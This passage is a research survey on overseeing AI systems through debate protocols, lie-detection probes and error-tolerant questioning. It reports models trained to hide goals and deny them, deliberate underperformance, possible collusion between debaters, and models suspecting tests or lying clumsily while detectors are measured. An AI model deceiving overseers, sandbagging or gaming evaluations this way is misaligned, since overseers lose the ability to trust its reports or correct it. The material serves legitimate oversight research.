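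Some of this overlap arises because all models tend to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by comparing each pair among 38 models with the other 36 on the same questions. They also measure how differently two models write, using a program that compresses text by finding repeated patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that differed most. Choosing models that write differently may therefore cut the overlap by about half, but does not remove it.

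These studies show that an overseer can't treat agreement between models as independent confirmation. They measured ordinary mistakes on exam questions, so they don't show how often different models would tell the same lie.

The Colombian test also shows that a majority vote can discard many correct answers. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a judge who could tell which of the conflicting answers was correct would have done far better than the majority. Debate is meant to help the judge identify the correct answer.

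### Checking one step of a computation

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a person to judge questions too hard to answer unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and the person decides which is right. In one form, called cross-examination, the first system (the prover) writes out a whole computation, the second (the challenger) points to one step, and the person checks only that step.

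Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse this for circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. Everyone knows the layout of the circuit, and the judge can look up any bit of the original input. Suppose the prover claims that the final output is 0 and the challenger claims that it is 1. They proceed as follows:

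1. The prover writes down the output of every gate.
2. The challenger names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, the output that the prover wrote for it, and its two inputs.
4. If the output is wrong, the challenger wins. Otherwise, the prover wins. (The challenger also wins by pointing out that the prover wrote 1 for the final output.)

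Suppose a circuit has the input bits 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate A is the AND of the first two bits, gate B is the OR of the last two, and gate C, the output, is the AND of A and B. All three gates should give 1. A prover claiming that the output is 0 could write 1, 1 and 0 for the gates, but then C does not follow from A and B. If it writes 0, 1 and 0 instead, C is consistent with A and B, but A does not follow from the input.

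The same is true of a circuit of any size. If every gate's output followed from its inputs, the final output would be correct, so a false final output means that at least one gate is faulty. If the prover is honest, no gate is faulty, so a dishonest challenger cannot correctly name one.

With s gates, the judge reads log s bits to learn which gate the challenger means, one bit for that gate's output and two for its inputs. The total is log s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for 2^20 (about a million) gates. The challenger does the searching, and the judge can use the last three bits to check the result instead of trusting it.

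If the circuit has few layers, the prover can avoid writing out every gate. Suppose the layers alternate between AND and OR, with an AND gate at the end. To defend an output of 0, the prover names an input to the AND gate that it says is 0. That input comes from an OR gate, so the challenger replies by naming an input to the OR gate that it says is 1. They take turns until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit per layer and then the input bit, so a circuit with 20 layers requires reading 21 bits.

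Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of bits the judge must read the debate query complexity. Their main theorem is that this number grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input, for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the computer a hint of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length. To keep the number this low, the two systems first hold an ordinary debate. The prover then writes out the calculation the judge would have used to evaluate the debate, and the challenger points to a faulty step in it.

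If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge needs to read at least log n bits, which is 20 for an input of a million bits. The theorem allows a constant multiple of this, so the judge may have to read 43 bits if, for example, evaluating the debate takes n² gates.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The theorem assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power and that there is an exact computation to check. For most questions, debaters would have to break a claim into smaller ones until a person can judge one directly. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value, and the first system defends the function by going through it step by step. The reviewer then objects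 to one step, which uses a library of existing code. In the end, the judge may only have to check which version of the library is installed.

This fails if the prover can split a claim so that neither side knows which part is false. Suppose the prover claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. The prover divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, so the challenger knows that one of the ten claims is false. Finding out which one would require factoring the number, which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments have also arisen naturally in experiments on debate.

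Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the challenger with an estimator, which does not have to find the flaw:

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true. The prover earns a first reward that depends on how far the two agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
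3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains if it named the direction of the difference correctly and loses if it did not.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim. A person judges the last one.

In the prime number example, the estimator says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. This makes the original claim false, although each smaller claim is 90% likely to be true. The prover can't tell which range contains the factor, so it will probably choose one without a factor. The estimator is then wrong by only ten percentage points, and after another split it is wrong by only one point, so the prover gains very little. The stakes also rise with each round, so an honest prover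 facing a dishonest estimator can recover its early losses when the person finally judges.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. If the prover splits a claim into q smaller claims in each round, the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten. The prover therefore has to split each claim into only a few parts.

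### Arguments that depend on every detail

An honest prover can be sure of winning this kind of debate only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its smaller claims do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each smaller claim with probability at most ε, in any combination, change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Arguments with a lower ρ are more robust.

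Suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong. If that quarter is picked at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4, but the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is 4. The argument about prime numbers holds only if all ten smaller claims are true, so a single error in a random place overturns it, and ρ is 10.

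An honest prover with only unstable arguments may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can still defeat false arguments on average, stable or not. Their first version, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The challenger then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random for the next round.

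Suppose the claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover has lied about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has more than a one-in-four chance of picking a lie. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could make a false claim look true, and the challenger might have to check all 50. In that case, it can object that the argument is too sensitive.

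If the debate has d levels, the challenger follows a false claim all the way to the judge with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough for a 99% chance of exposing a lie. If each claim splits into 99, the lowest level has 9.5 billion claims, far more than the number of debates.

Li and colleagues show that honesty is the best strategy for each system, whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, the estimator had to adapt its strategy to the prover's, and the guarantee held only on average over many questions. They also prove that a protocol that assumes nothing about how human judgements relate to one another cannot use substantially fewer than ρ^d of them. Arguments that depend on every detail therefore still take many human judgements to check.

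"The system altered none of these million files" is an extreme example. One altered file makes the claim false, so splitting it into a million claims about single files gives ρ = 1,000,000. A debate can't establish the claim efficiently this way. But if the system did alter a file and the challenger knows which one, the challenger can name it for the judge to open.

### If the two systems cooperate

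A debate fails if the challenger does not try to expose the prover. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) calls the need for one honest system a strong assumption. Two systems that cooperate are in effect a single answerer, so the earlier impossibility argument applies to them.

The usual reply is that the systems have opposite incentives, because one's gain is the other's loss. That holds if each system's main goal is to win the debate, but it may not if they share a more important goal, which is a particular concern when both are copies of the same model. Even without cooperating, systems that make the same mistakes can fail to catch each other's wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake.

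Adding more challengers helps only partly, because they may all overlook the same fault. In cross-examination, a false accusation fails the judge's check, so dishonest challengers can't defeat an honest prover. If the prover lies, one honest and capable challenger is enough to expose the lie, even if all the others stay silent, so an honest majority is unnecessary. For a circuit of a million gates, each extra challenger adds at most 23 bits to what the judge reads.

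Chiesa and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no opponent. If a conclusion depends on outside information, such as a laboratory result or a doctor's opinion, the source can digitally sign each answer. An AI system can't forge these signatures, so it can use a single-prover proof to show that its conclusion follows from genuine answers. The overseer then has to trust the sources instead of a second AI system.

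Holland, Zhu and Xue show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a correct verdict does not determine what else the exchange conveys to the judge.

### People with honest and dishonest advisers

A human judge may also be unable to tell which of two expert arguments is better. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed studying this with chess in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021), because chess programs are far stronger than people. In their design, a player receives advice from a program built to make them either win or lose, and the player does not know which. Bad advisers are common enough that ignoring all advice is better than always following it.

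Miller and colleagues wanted to know what share of advisers must be friendly before players benefit from listening to them. They would find a threshold of 20% more reassuring than one of 40%. They also suggested having a friendly adviser and a deceptive one debate in front of the player.

An amateur organiser later ran two games with human advisers, and the player won one and lost the other. In the first, which the organiser describes in *Deception Chess*, the player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the three advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a computer program whose rating the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. All three advisers discussed the moves with the player in a group chat, but two of them wanted the player to lose.

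The player won, but afterwards gave a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray the player late, but the computer played so badly that the chance never came. The liar once made up a warning that the honest adviser's move could get the player's queen trapped. The player believed it and chose another move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the made-up warning may have saved the game. The player also rejected a strong move from the honest adviser because it looked suspicious.

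The player judged each suggested move on its merits rather than trying to work out who was lying. They also avoided positions that looked risky and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. Judging moves this way requires enough skill to recognise a good move when someone else suggests it.

The player in the second game was a beginner and lost. The advisers were rated about 1900 on a chess website. The honest adviser insisted the decisive capture was a terrible mistake, but time was running out and the player followed a liar's advice. Confusion about chess notation and the number of liars also contributed. The organiser thought the wider gap in skill had helped the liars. The advisers could not discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they had to appeal to general principles, and the honest adviser found it harder to show why his moves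 were better.

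## How do AI systems behave as answerers and questioners?

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, give false answers in guessing games even when they have no reason to mislead, and one false answer usually loses the game. Researchers have also tried to catch deliberate lies by asking a model follow-up questions. This works fairly well when the model has been instructed to lie, but is less reliable when it has been trained to lie.

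### Twenty questions between two copies of a model

Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had six models play both sides of a guessing game. The questioner sees between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, one of which is the target. The answerer runs on the same model but sees only the target and the question, and replies "yes" or "no". With N paragraphs, the questioner gets exactly log N questions and then has to name the target. Even with an honest answerer, log N is the minimum number of questions needed, so the questioner has none left for checking an answer.

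Each model played 68 games. Three AI judges then looked for false answers, and the table leaves out each judge's verdicts on its own games.

| Model | Games won | Games with a false answer (average of judges) | "Yes" to the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 7.7 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 2.5 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 13.0 | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 9.7 | 44% |
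| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 32.7 | 22% |

The five leading models together won 95% of their games with four paragraphs, 75% with 64 and 55% with 1,024. Potash attributes the decline to larger searches having more rounds, each with about the same risk of failure. If each round succeeds with probability p, the chance of winning is p^(log N), and Potash estimates p at 0.928. That number is best read as the factor by which the win rate is multiplied with each added round. If it were the actual chance of success in each round, the models would win only 47% of games with 1,024 paragraphs. Potash's fitted curve gives 56% for those games, but it also gives an impossible 101% for four paragraphs. It is also unclear whether failures in different rounds are independent. The abstract reports a test that found no sign of dependence, but a later section says that nobody tested the assumption.

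A game from the pilot phase shows why one false answer does so much damage. The questioner had to find a paragraph about Vocento, a Spanish media company, among 32 paragraphs. The questioner asked about the United States, which split the paragraphs 16 to 16, and then about Europe, which split the remaining 16 evenly. The answerer falsely said that the subject had no connection with a European country. The other four answers were true, but the only paragraph that fitted all five was about a ship called Sea Shepherd II, so the questioner ended up there without seeing any contradiction that would reveal the error.

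The answerer had followed its instructions, because the pilot prompt told it to rely on the document alone and the document never mentions that Spain is in Europe. Potash rewrote the prompt to allow ordinary knowledge. Another kind of question caused trouble too. When the questioner asked whether the subject was associated with "Spain rather than Italy", the answerer, which had no context for the mention of Italy, said "no".

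### False answers that are nearly all "no"

About half of the lost games contained a false answer about the target. In almost all the others, every answer was true, but no question had distinguished the target from the paragraph the questioner named. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with false answers accounting for 32 of its 40 losses.

Potash inspected 34 false answers from this model on which all three judges agreed, and 32 were a false "no", even though the prompt included a specific instruction not to default to "no" when uncertain. Most of the errors concerned something stated in the paragraph's first sentence. For example, the model answered "no" to "Is the subject a woman?" about Daniella Alonso, whom the paragraph introduces as "an American actress". In seven games it denied that a person was an individual human being.

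These are mistakes rather than strategic lies, because both copies of the model win or lose together and nothing in the prompt rewards the answerer for misleading its partner. Potash has no explanation for the bias. It doesn't reflect general weakness, since Claude Opus 5 ranked first in a broad comparison of AI models when it came out.

Errors this one-sided are close to half-lies, so a questioner who knew about them could rely on a "yes" and recheck a "no". Repeating the question might not help much, because the same question got the same wrong answer in seven different games, and independent random errors would not repeat like that.

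### Does the answerer keep to one secret?

In Potash's game, the answerer's prompt includes the target every time, so the answerer can't switch to another item. But a chatbot asked to think of an animal may be an uncommitted answerer, even if nobody intended that. Unless it writes its choice down, any animal that fits its answers so far could still be the target. Potash's results don't cover this case.

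In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then made requests such as translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on an older base model acted on the trained assumption 60% of the time, and those built on a newer one did so 78% of the time. Even a perfectly consistent model would score below 100%, because some of the requests can be met without assuming a gender. An earlier model from another group, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed a man 23% of the time. Training can therefore give a model a secret that shapes most of its answers, but the model may still contradict that secret.

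There is less evidence on how well models keep up a lie under questioning, and it is mixed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, put Google's Gemini into invented scenarios where it had a reason to lie. When they told it to stop roleplaying and describe itself, it almost always dropped the role. But when its instructions said that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't.

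A smaller Google model, Gemma 3 27B, admitted its deception without any follow-up questions. The user told it that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Cooney and colleagues dropped one of their trained models because it wouldn't lie consistently enough to be useful. None of these models had much of its own at stake, so their lapses are little evidence of how long a model with a goal to protect could lie consistently.

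### Follow-up questions about something else

Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues started this line of lie detection in 2023 with *How to Catch an AI Liar*. As Cooney and colleagues describe the method, the overseer follows a suspect reply with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" on each. A simple statistical classifier, trained on known lies and honest replies, then uses the 50 numbers to predict whether the suspect reply was a lie.

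Unlike the questions in the game, which narrow down the possible items, these follow-up questions reveal nothing about the item, and the overseer doesn't need to know their true answers. The method depends on lying having side effects that the model doesn't control. A liar that answered all 50 questions exactly as it would have after an honest reply would escape detection. This follows from the argument about imitating an honest system.

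The method had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

### Asking "Did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues ask the obvious question, but instead of trusting the reply they look at the model's internal activity while it answers. They build the detector in these steps:

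1. Instruct the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie.
2. Ask which country a famous city is in, using only cities that the model places correctly when it has no reason to lie.
3. Ask "Did you lie in the last message?"
4. Record the activity in one layer of the model's network at the word "yes" or "no", and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the lies from the honest replies.
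5. Set the alarm threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary conversations.

Because some liars in the training data confess and others deny lying, the probe has to learn more than which word the model chose.

The test used trivia questions and 64 prompts that led the model to lie, half of which also told it to maintain the lie if challenged. Across 31 models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest replies it passes. A probe that scores 0.82 and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies catches 65% of lies. The probe was more accurate on more capable models. Two gentler wordings, which asked whether the answer had been honest or truthful, scored 0.79.

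Performance fell when the lies came from training instead of instructions. The researchers trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deliberately doing badly at maths, and to deny these behaviours. The table gives median balanced accuracy, and its figures for instructed lies come from the original models, before this training.

| Method | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
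|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probe without a follow-up question | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

At a 1% false alarm rate, a score of 0.65 means catching only 31% of lies. The training seems to cause the low score, because the "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues gave a model the same secret about the user's gender as an instruction.

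Another AI model that read the liars' written reasoning did better, scoring 0.82. That score overstates its ability, because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

A contest in July 2026 produced even weaker results for follow-up questions. According to EleutherAI, a research group that entered it, the organisers' version of the "Did you lie?" probe averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, which is no better than guessing. When the group later tested five simple probes on a wide range of lies, each one gave honest replies higher suspicion scores than lies on at least one dataset.

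The group did much better with a small second model that first answered the original question and then checked the suspect's claims. This is closer to fact-checking than to interrogation, and it would not help an overseer who can learn which file the system altered only by questioning the system.

The checking model could sometimes detect a lie even when the wording of the reply gave no clue. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judging models separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They apparently relied on whether they could answer the question themselves, since models tend to be able to answer the same questions. Whether a small judge could answer the question predicted false denials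 even better, with an AUROC of 0.82.

### Falsehoods that a transcript can't reveal

Two models can each say "I have no hidden goal" in conversations that match word for word, yet the statement may be true of one and false of the other. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to tell such cases apart. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, nearly all of which contained enough information to determine whether the model had knowingly said something false, for example by misreporting the result of a calculation it had just received. They then tested whether the probes could also recognise falsehoods that the transcript contains no evidence of.

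The researchers removed the model's written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They filled in the model's answer themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two. This cancels out whatever else in the conversation might affect the score.

Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and nearly 1.00 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately did badly at maths. The median was about 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe on Cooney and colleagues' own tests. The two sets of tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a reader of the model's reasoning had recognised, which may have made the task easier.

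Much of this signal was available without a probe. When the researchers compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" and "no" to "Did you respond truthfully?", the median AUROC was also about 0.91. A model that always denies lying may still give that denial a slightly lower probability than an honest model would, which an overseer who sees only the final word would miss. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that access to one layer of internal activity matters most for detecting lies and that further layers add little. For kinds of lies that were not in the training data, more access did not always help.

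The most troubling failure involved a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained. With business customers, it steered questions about computing hardware towards Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denied doing so. With customers on the free plan, it behaved normally. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials made to free customers. The researchers suggest that when the model serves free customers, it does not believe it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs. If they are right, an overseer could ask a system about a hidden goal and get a sincere denial, even though the system pursues that goal in other conversations.

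Something similar may explain the maths result. Once the conversation included an example of the model doing badly on purpose, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

### Which false answers are lies?

In the mathematical problems, every false answer counts as a lie. People who build lie detectors have to decide which false answers are lies, because they need labelled examples to train and test the detector. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have reliable examples of what worries them most, a system that systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

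It is hard to tell whether a model that gives false answers is trying to deceive the listener or repeating a learned response. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding only to the name, whatever Alice believes. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the listener seems to believe and see whether the model's answers change.

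Role play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one widely used test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility under the White House and is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, including a description of its own "ramrod straight" posture, which suggests that it was writing fiction. Instructions can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues think this happened when Gemini insisted that it was Qwen, in which case it wasn't lying.

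Both 2026 studies of probes set intent aside and look for statements that the model itself treats as false. That still requires evidence of what the model treats as true. Cooney and colleagues look for this evidence in the model's written reasoning. They acknowledge that this is circular, because establishing what the model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method already catches. Smith and colleagues point out that asking repeatedly in different words often establishes what a model believes, but may fail in the case that matters, when the model is keeping up a lie.

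### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in an experiment. When Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether the Secret Service prompt and others like it could come from real use, the larger and newer models rated most of the prompts implausible. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The questions may have prompted these answers, so they don't show that a model would recognise an experiment without being asked.

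Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have already seen some of the most advanced models behave strategically during evaluations.

To interpret how often a model suspects it is being tested during tests, an overseer also needs to know how often it suspects this in real use. The hidden tests that Chen and colleagues analysed work only if the model can't tell a test from the real task. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests. If it also suspects this in 96% of real conversations, it can't tell the two apart and has a reason to behave well in both. If it suspects this in only 5% of real conversations, it can behave well in tests and lie in the other 95% of real conversations.

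Cooney and colleagues describe a further risk for lie detectors, which is that a capable model could lie clumsily while researchers are measuring a detector's accuracy and more carefully afterwards. The measured accuracy would then be too high.

### Models as questioners

In Potash's game, a good first question splits the paragraphs in half. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, with "yes" answers to 49% of their first questions. They were also the only models that regularly divided the paragraphs by title, for example by asking whether the name begins with a letter from A to G. Roughly a quarter of their questions did this when there were 64 or more paragraphs. Claude Opus 5 never divided them by title, and it opened both a game with 16 paragraphs and one with 1,024 by asking whether the subject was an individual human being. Only 22% of the answers it got were "yes", but some of the "no"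 answers were false, so its questions were less narrow than that figure suggests.

*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) presents a method for choosing questions when an opponent has picked the item that is hardest to find. Suppose the items are "Oppenheimer", "Alan Turing" and "A Beautiful Mind", and each of three available questions singles out a different one. If the questioner always starts with the same question, the opponent will pick one of the two items that take two questions to find. If the questioner starts with a random question, the first question has a one-in-three chance of finding the item, whichever one the opponent picked, so the average falls from 2 questions to 5/3.

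This gain exists only because the answerer has to choose before hearing the question. An uncommitted answerer could hear the question and then give the answer that leaves two items, so the questioner would always need two questions. Commitment doesn't change what a questioner can guarantee, but it can lower the average number of questions for a questioner who chooses at random.

In larger searches, a language model proposes a few questions at each turn. The method looks a limited number of turns ahead, calculates the best probability of asking each question, and draws one at random using those probabilities. Cui and colleagues report that in every setting they tested, this did better in the worst case than simply prompting the model or using a method that assumes all items are equally likely. The method can also give some items more weight, as when a doctor needs to identify a dangerous disease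 quickly.

Their opponent is allowed to choose the item but not to lie, and they assume the model answering the questions makes no mistakes. Potash's results suggest that models get 0.6% to 10% of such questions wrong. The method discards every item that conflicts with any answer, so a single wrong answer permanently removes the right item.

Benchmarks of interactive puzzles have mostly tested whether models can plan their questions. *MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle called Find the Impostors, in which the model names three players and learns whether most of them are impostors. A program gives the replies, which are always true. In another puzzle, the password changes after every wrong guess, following a rule the model knows. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60% of the easy puzzles about finding fixed hidden information and 28% of the hard ones.

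In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on working out hidden rules by choosing inputs and observing the results. OpenAI's o3 did best, but all the models were poor at planning what to try next and adjusting the plan as results came in. Newer models have overtaken those tested in both benchmarks, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability.

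Handling false answers is a separate skill, and an experiment can measure it only if the questioner gets more questions than it would need if every answer were true. With 1,024 paragraphs, Pelc's rule for one lie requires 14 questions, four more than Potash allowed. With 14 questions, a model that could divide the paragraphs freely and kept an accurate tally of contradictions would find the target despite any one false answer.

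## How should an overseer put the questions together?

Suppose an AI system has altered one of 1,024 files and knows which one, and the overseer assumes that the system will give at most two false answers. The shortest method guaranteed to find the file takes 18 questions. It is harder to decide whether the limit of two is believable, and to arrange the questions so that the overseer notices if the system gives more false answers than that.

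### From 50 questions to 18

Ten binary digits identify one file among 1,024. If the answerer lies at most twice, an overseer can find the file by asking about each digit five times and accepting the majority answer, which takes 50 questions. Asking about each digit only until three answers agree takes at most 32 questions, since the general formula of Dhagat and colleagues gives 3 × 10 + 2.

By the volume bound, finding one file among 1,024 takes at least 18 questions when up to two answers may be lies. With 17 questions, each file can produce 1 + 17 + 136 = 154 different sequences of answers, so the 1,024 files need 157,696 sequences, but only 131,072 exist. With 18 questions, they need 176,128 of the 262,144 that exist. Auletta and colleagues report a theorem of Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc that, for two lies, the minimum set by the volume bound is enough whenever the number of items is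 a power of two.

Two batches of questions achieve this here. The overseer first asks for the ten digits. Whatever the reply, one file fits all ten answers, ten files fit all but one, and 45 fit all but two. The overseer then separates these 56 files with a second batch of eight questions, using the same method as in the earlier example with 8,192 items. The second batch uses 37 + 90 + 45 = 172 of the 256 possible replies, and each question names about 25 files.

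A fixed list of 18 questions works too. It needs 1,024 patterns of true answers, any two of which differ in at least five places. Tables of codes give at most 673 such patterns for 17 questions and at least 1,024 for 18. The fixed list therefore reaches the volume bound here. *Least Adaptive Optimal Search with Unreliable Tests* (Mundici, Cicalese and Vaccaro, 2000) calls such lists the exception once the answerer may lie twice, whereas two batches of questions always reach the bound if the search space is large enough.

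| Method | Questions | Timing | What a question names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit five times | 50 | All at once | One digit |
| Each digit until three answers agree | At most 32 | 30 at once, then up to 2 more | One digit |
| Comparisons | At most 20 | One at a time | One file number |
| Ten digits, then eight lists | 18 | Two batches | One digit, then about 25 files |
| Fixed list from a code | 18 | All at once | At least 351 files |

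The last figure follows from the code tables. The other 17 questions must distinguish between all the files with the same true answer to one question, so there can be at most 673 of them, which leaves at least 351 with the opposite answer. A program can easily read a list of 351 files, but a system that misreads one entry may give a false answer by accident, which counts as one of the two false answers allowed. Comparisons require two more questions and are much harder to misread. An overseer can usually avoid the two extra questions by asking about two ranges of file numbers at a time, as Cicalese and Rossi note.

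### Twelve questions if nothing goes wrong

An overseer who expects honest answers can save more questions by looking for a contradiction first. After the ten questions about digits, one file agrees with every answer. The overseer asks "Is it this file?" twice. If both answers are "yes", the search ends after 12 questions, because any other file would require at least three lies.

If one of the answers is "no", the overseer should keep the tallies rather than start again. At least one answer was a lie, so a fresh search would have to withstand only one more lie, but it would still take 14 questions, for a total of up to 26. With the tallies kept, a "no" to the first check leaves eleven files with one contradiction and 45 with two, and eight more questions are enough to identify the file. A "yes" followed by a "no" leaves one file with one contradiction and ten with two, which takes four more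 questions. The whole search never exceeds 19 questions.

This method takes at most one question more than the minimum, and it may let the overseer stop after 12. Unlike pure detection, it also recovers the truth.

### What a third lie does

If the system tells three lies instead of two, both methods can name the wrong file without meeting a contradiction. When the system gives the same false answer to the first three questions about one digit, the 32-question method accepts that answer and names the wrong file after 30 questions. The 12-question method names the wrong file if the system lies about one digit and then confirms that file twice.

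With the 18-question list, some pairs of files differ in exactly five answers. If the system lies on three of those five questions, its replies differ from the wrong file's answers in only two places. The overseer then concludes that the system lied twice, "corrects" two true answers, and names the wrong file.

Asking 50 questions gives no more protection against this. Two files that differ in one digit still differ in only five answers, so three lies are again enough. The longer list does better against careless errors. If three false answers fall at random among the 50, the chance that all three concern the same digit is about 0.5%. Otherwise every majority is right, and the overseer can tell from the three minority answers that the system exceeded its budget.

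The 18-question list can also sometimes detect a third lie, because about a third of all possible replies are more than two lies away from every file. A few extra questions guarantee that a third lie is detected. The table gives the shortest fixed lists for 1,024 files when the overseer corrects up to two lies and treats any reply further from every file as a failure.

| Questions | Least difference between two files | Numbers of lies always noticed as too many | Lies needed to name the wrong file |
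|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | None | 3 |
| 19 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 21 | 7 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| 22 | 8 | 3, 4 or 5 | 6 |

With 22 questions, a reply with five lies still differs from every wrong file in at least three places, so the overseer can't mistake it for a wrong file with two lies. The four extra questions therefore double the number of lies needed to mislead the search. For an overseer who has any doubt about the budget, they are a better choice than 32 more questions of plain repetition.

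If opening a file shows whether it was altered, the overseer can guard against lies with even less work by opening the file that the search identifies. This exposes a wrong result however many lies led to it. The extra questions matter when opening the file doesn't show whether it was altered, for example because the change is a subtle weakness in a long program.

### How many control questions?

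Spare questions reveal a failed assumption after the fact, while control questions, whose true answers the overseer already knows, can give some reason to make the assumption beforehand. Suppose the system can't tell control questions from the others and lies independently in 5% of its answers. It then passes n control questions with probability 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 questions and 4.8% for 59. The overseer therefore needs 59 control questions to expose such a system with at least 95% probability.

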